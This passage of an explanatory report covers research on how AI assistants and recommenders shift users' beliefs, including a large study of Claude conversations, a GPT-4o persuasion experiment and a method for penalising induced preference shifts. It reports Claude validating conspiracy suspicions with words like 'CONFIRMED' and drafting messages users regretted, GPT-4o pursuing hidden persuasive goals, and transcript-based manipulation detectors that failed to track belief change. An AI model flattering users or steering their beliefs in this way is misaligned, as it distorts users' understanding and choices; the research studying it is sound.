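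Measuring beliefs at the start reduces the number of people a study needs, because much of the variation in final answers reflects what people already thought. If initial and final answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the initial ones cuts the required number by 64 per cent. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations then takes about 3,000 people per group. Studies have to recruit more people to allow for dropouts, which can also bias the result if the reasons for leaving differ between groups.

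Averages can hide effects limited to a few users, in trials as well as in paired tests. If an assistant shifts 2 per cent of its users by one standard deviation and leaves the rest unchanged, the average effect is 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it would take more than 50,000 people per group. Finding no average effect in a few hundred people is therefore weak evidence that nobody was affected.

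### What 1.5 million Claude conversations show

Companies hold far more conversations than an experiment could collect, though usually without random assignment or any measure of what users believed beforehand. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave a person less able to understand their situation or act on their values:

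| Kind of distortion | What could happen | Severe potential, as a share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user adopts the AI's moral judgements in place of their own | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user lets the AI make a choice or write a message that doesn't reflect their values | 1 in 6,000 |

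The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study, which reports mild cases of each kind of distortion in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

To protect users' privacy, a small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, so the exact number of severe cases is uncertain.

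Claude usually did what users asked instead of pushing them in a direction they had resisted. Some users asked whether they were right to suspect a conspiracy, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". When others asked whether a partner was abusive, Claude gave a firm verdict, and when they asked what to text someone they were dating, it wrote a complete script. In cases of potential reality distortion, Claude validated a user's belief much more often than it invented a false claim.

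Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had higher approval than average. This fits the concern that training on approval can reward harmful answers, but people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The data also don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

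The researchers then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit disempowering answers and had the reward model choose among up to 32 answers to each. Its choices did not raise or lower the rate of disempowering answers by much. Users had approved of such answers, but the reward model did not strongly favour them, and it did little to prevent them.

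Some conversations contained signs that a distortion had actually occurred. In about 50 cases that the researchers summarised, users had sent a partner, ex-partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Across the whole sample, Claude Opus 4.5 found signs of actual action distortion in about 1 in 5,600 conversations and of actual reality distortion in about 1 in 2,100. Among rated conversations, approval was below average in those with signs of actual action distortion but above average in those with signs of actual reality distortion, perhaps because people who have adopted a false belief may not know that there is anything to regret.

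Sharma and colleagues treat these rates as likely lower bounds, because many people who regret a message will never tell Claude. However, classifier errors could inflate the rates. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations, those errors would account for more than half the apparent cases of action distortion.

The main figures measure the potential for disempowerment because one transcript can't show what someone believed beforehand or would have believed without Claude. If Claude confirms the teacher's suspicion that the council is corrupt, she may become more certain, she may have been certain already, or she may dismiss the answer. The paper compares this with a doctor, whose control over treatment creates the potential to disempower patients even when the doctor acts in their interests.

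The study does not isolate the effect of personalisation either, because it did not compare similar users with and without memory. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant with lasting knowledge of a user's values might cause less distortion. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

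### Can a transcript reveal a change of mind?

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how far a conversation's text reveals its effect on the user. In the study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In some groups the model had a hidden goal, and in some it had a profile of the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

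The researchers then scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137 and accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in belief change. People's beliefs can stay the same despite manipulative language, or change a lot during a conversation that looks harmless. Shen and colleagues did not test the classifiers from the Claude study, but their result is a good reason not to assume that a flagged conversation changed the user's beliefs.

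### Predicting preference shifts before release

A trial measures influence only after people have been exposed to it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting it beforehand. Their method uses records from an old recommender to estimate how a new one would change people's preferences:

1. Collect the lists of items that the old recommender showed each user, and the items the user chose.
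2. Train a neural network to infer the user's current preferences from this history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes a rule for how they lead to choices, in which people are more likely to choose items that suit them.
3. Have the new recommender produce a list, and use the inferred preferences to simulate the user's choice.
4. Add that choice to the history, infer the user's preferences again, and continue for as many steps as needed.
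5. Run the simulation many times and average the results.

The method then compares the predicted preferences with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" preferences the user would develop if a recommender showed items at random, which approximates having no recommender. To discourage large departures from these baselines, training maximises the sum of three scores for the chosen items:

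$$r(\text{current preferences}) + r(\text{initial preferences}) + r(\text{natural preferences})$$

A recommender that gives someone a new taste and then satisfies it does well on the first score. It does badly on the other two if the items would not have suited the person's earlier tastes, or the tastes they would have had without the recommender's influence.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. The results for recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement were:

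| How well the chosen items suited | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty greatly reduced the unwanted shifts but also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it might be significant for a company that earns money from engagement. The penalised recommender also got less engagement than an ordinary short-sighted one, which scored 5.71.

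For these results, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew. In a more realistic test, the recommenders trained on the neural network's predictions. The penalty then cut engagement by 14 per cent, from 6.40 to 5.48, and still raised the total from 3.36 to 15.52. The network ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly but overestimated the total for the unpenalised one from the table, giving 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. A company relying on such predictions might therefore underestimate the harm.

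The researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement. The simulated users also started with similar preferences and changed according to fairly simple rules. The experiment shows that the method can work when its assumptions are roughly right, but not how well it would work on real people.

### From recommendations to conversation

Applying the method to an assistant would require a model of how users' beliefs lead to their replies. Someone's choice of film from a list is fairly direct evidence of what they want, but when the teacher writes "fair point", she may have changed her mind or may just want to end the argument. Developers would need to survey some users' beliefs regularly to check the model's inferences.

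They would also need conversations in which some of the assistant's behaviour had been chosen at random. Otherwise, if the assistant agrees most with users who are already becoming more certain, the model could attribute that existing trend to the assistant's agreement. A random recommender would be a poor baseline, because an assistant that gives random answers is useless. Data from users randomly assigned to a generic assistant or to none would provide a better baseline.

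The penalty would have to change so that it did not discourage the assistant from correcting the teacher's mistakes. Myakala and colleagues suggest penalising belief change that occurs without evidence and rewarding change that follows from evidence, but they have not trained a model this way. As with their index, the hard part would be deciding how much change a given piece of evidence justifies.

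Shen and colleagues made the closest attempt so far at the prediction step. They gave four language models the transcript of each conversation and the person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the text contained some information about the change. But the typical error was 20 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have done almost as well. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores did not consistently help.

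This was also an easier task than the one Carroll and colleagues set themselves. The language models were given a conversation that had already taken place and only had to predict what the person would say immediately afterwards. A developer would need to predict beliefs months ahead, after conversations with an assistant that nobody had yet used. With errors this large, the developer would often penalise an assistant for changes that had not happened and miss ones that had.
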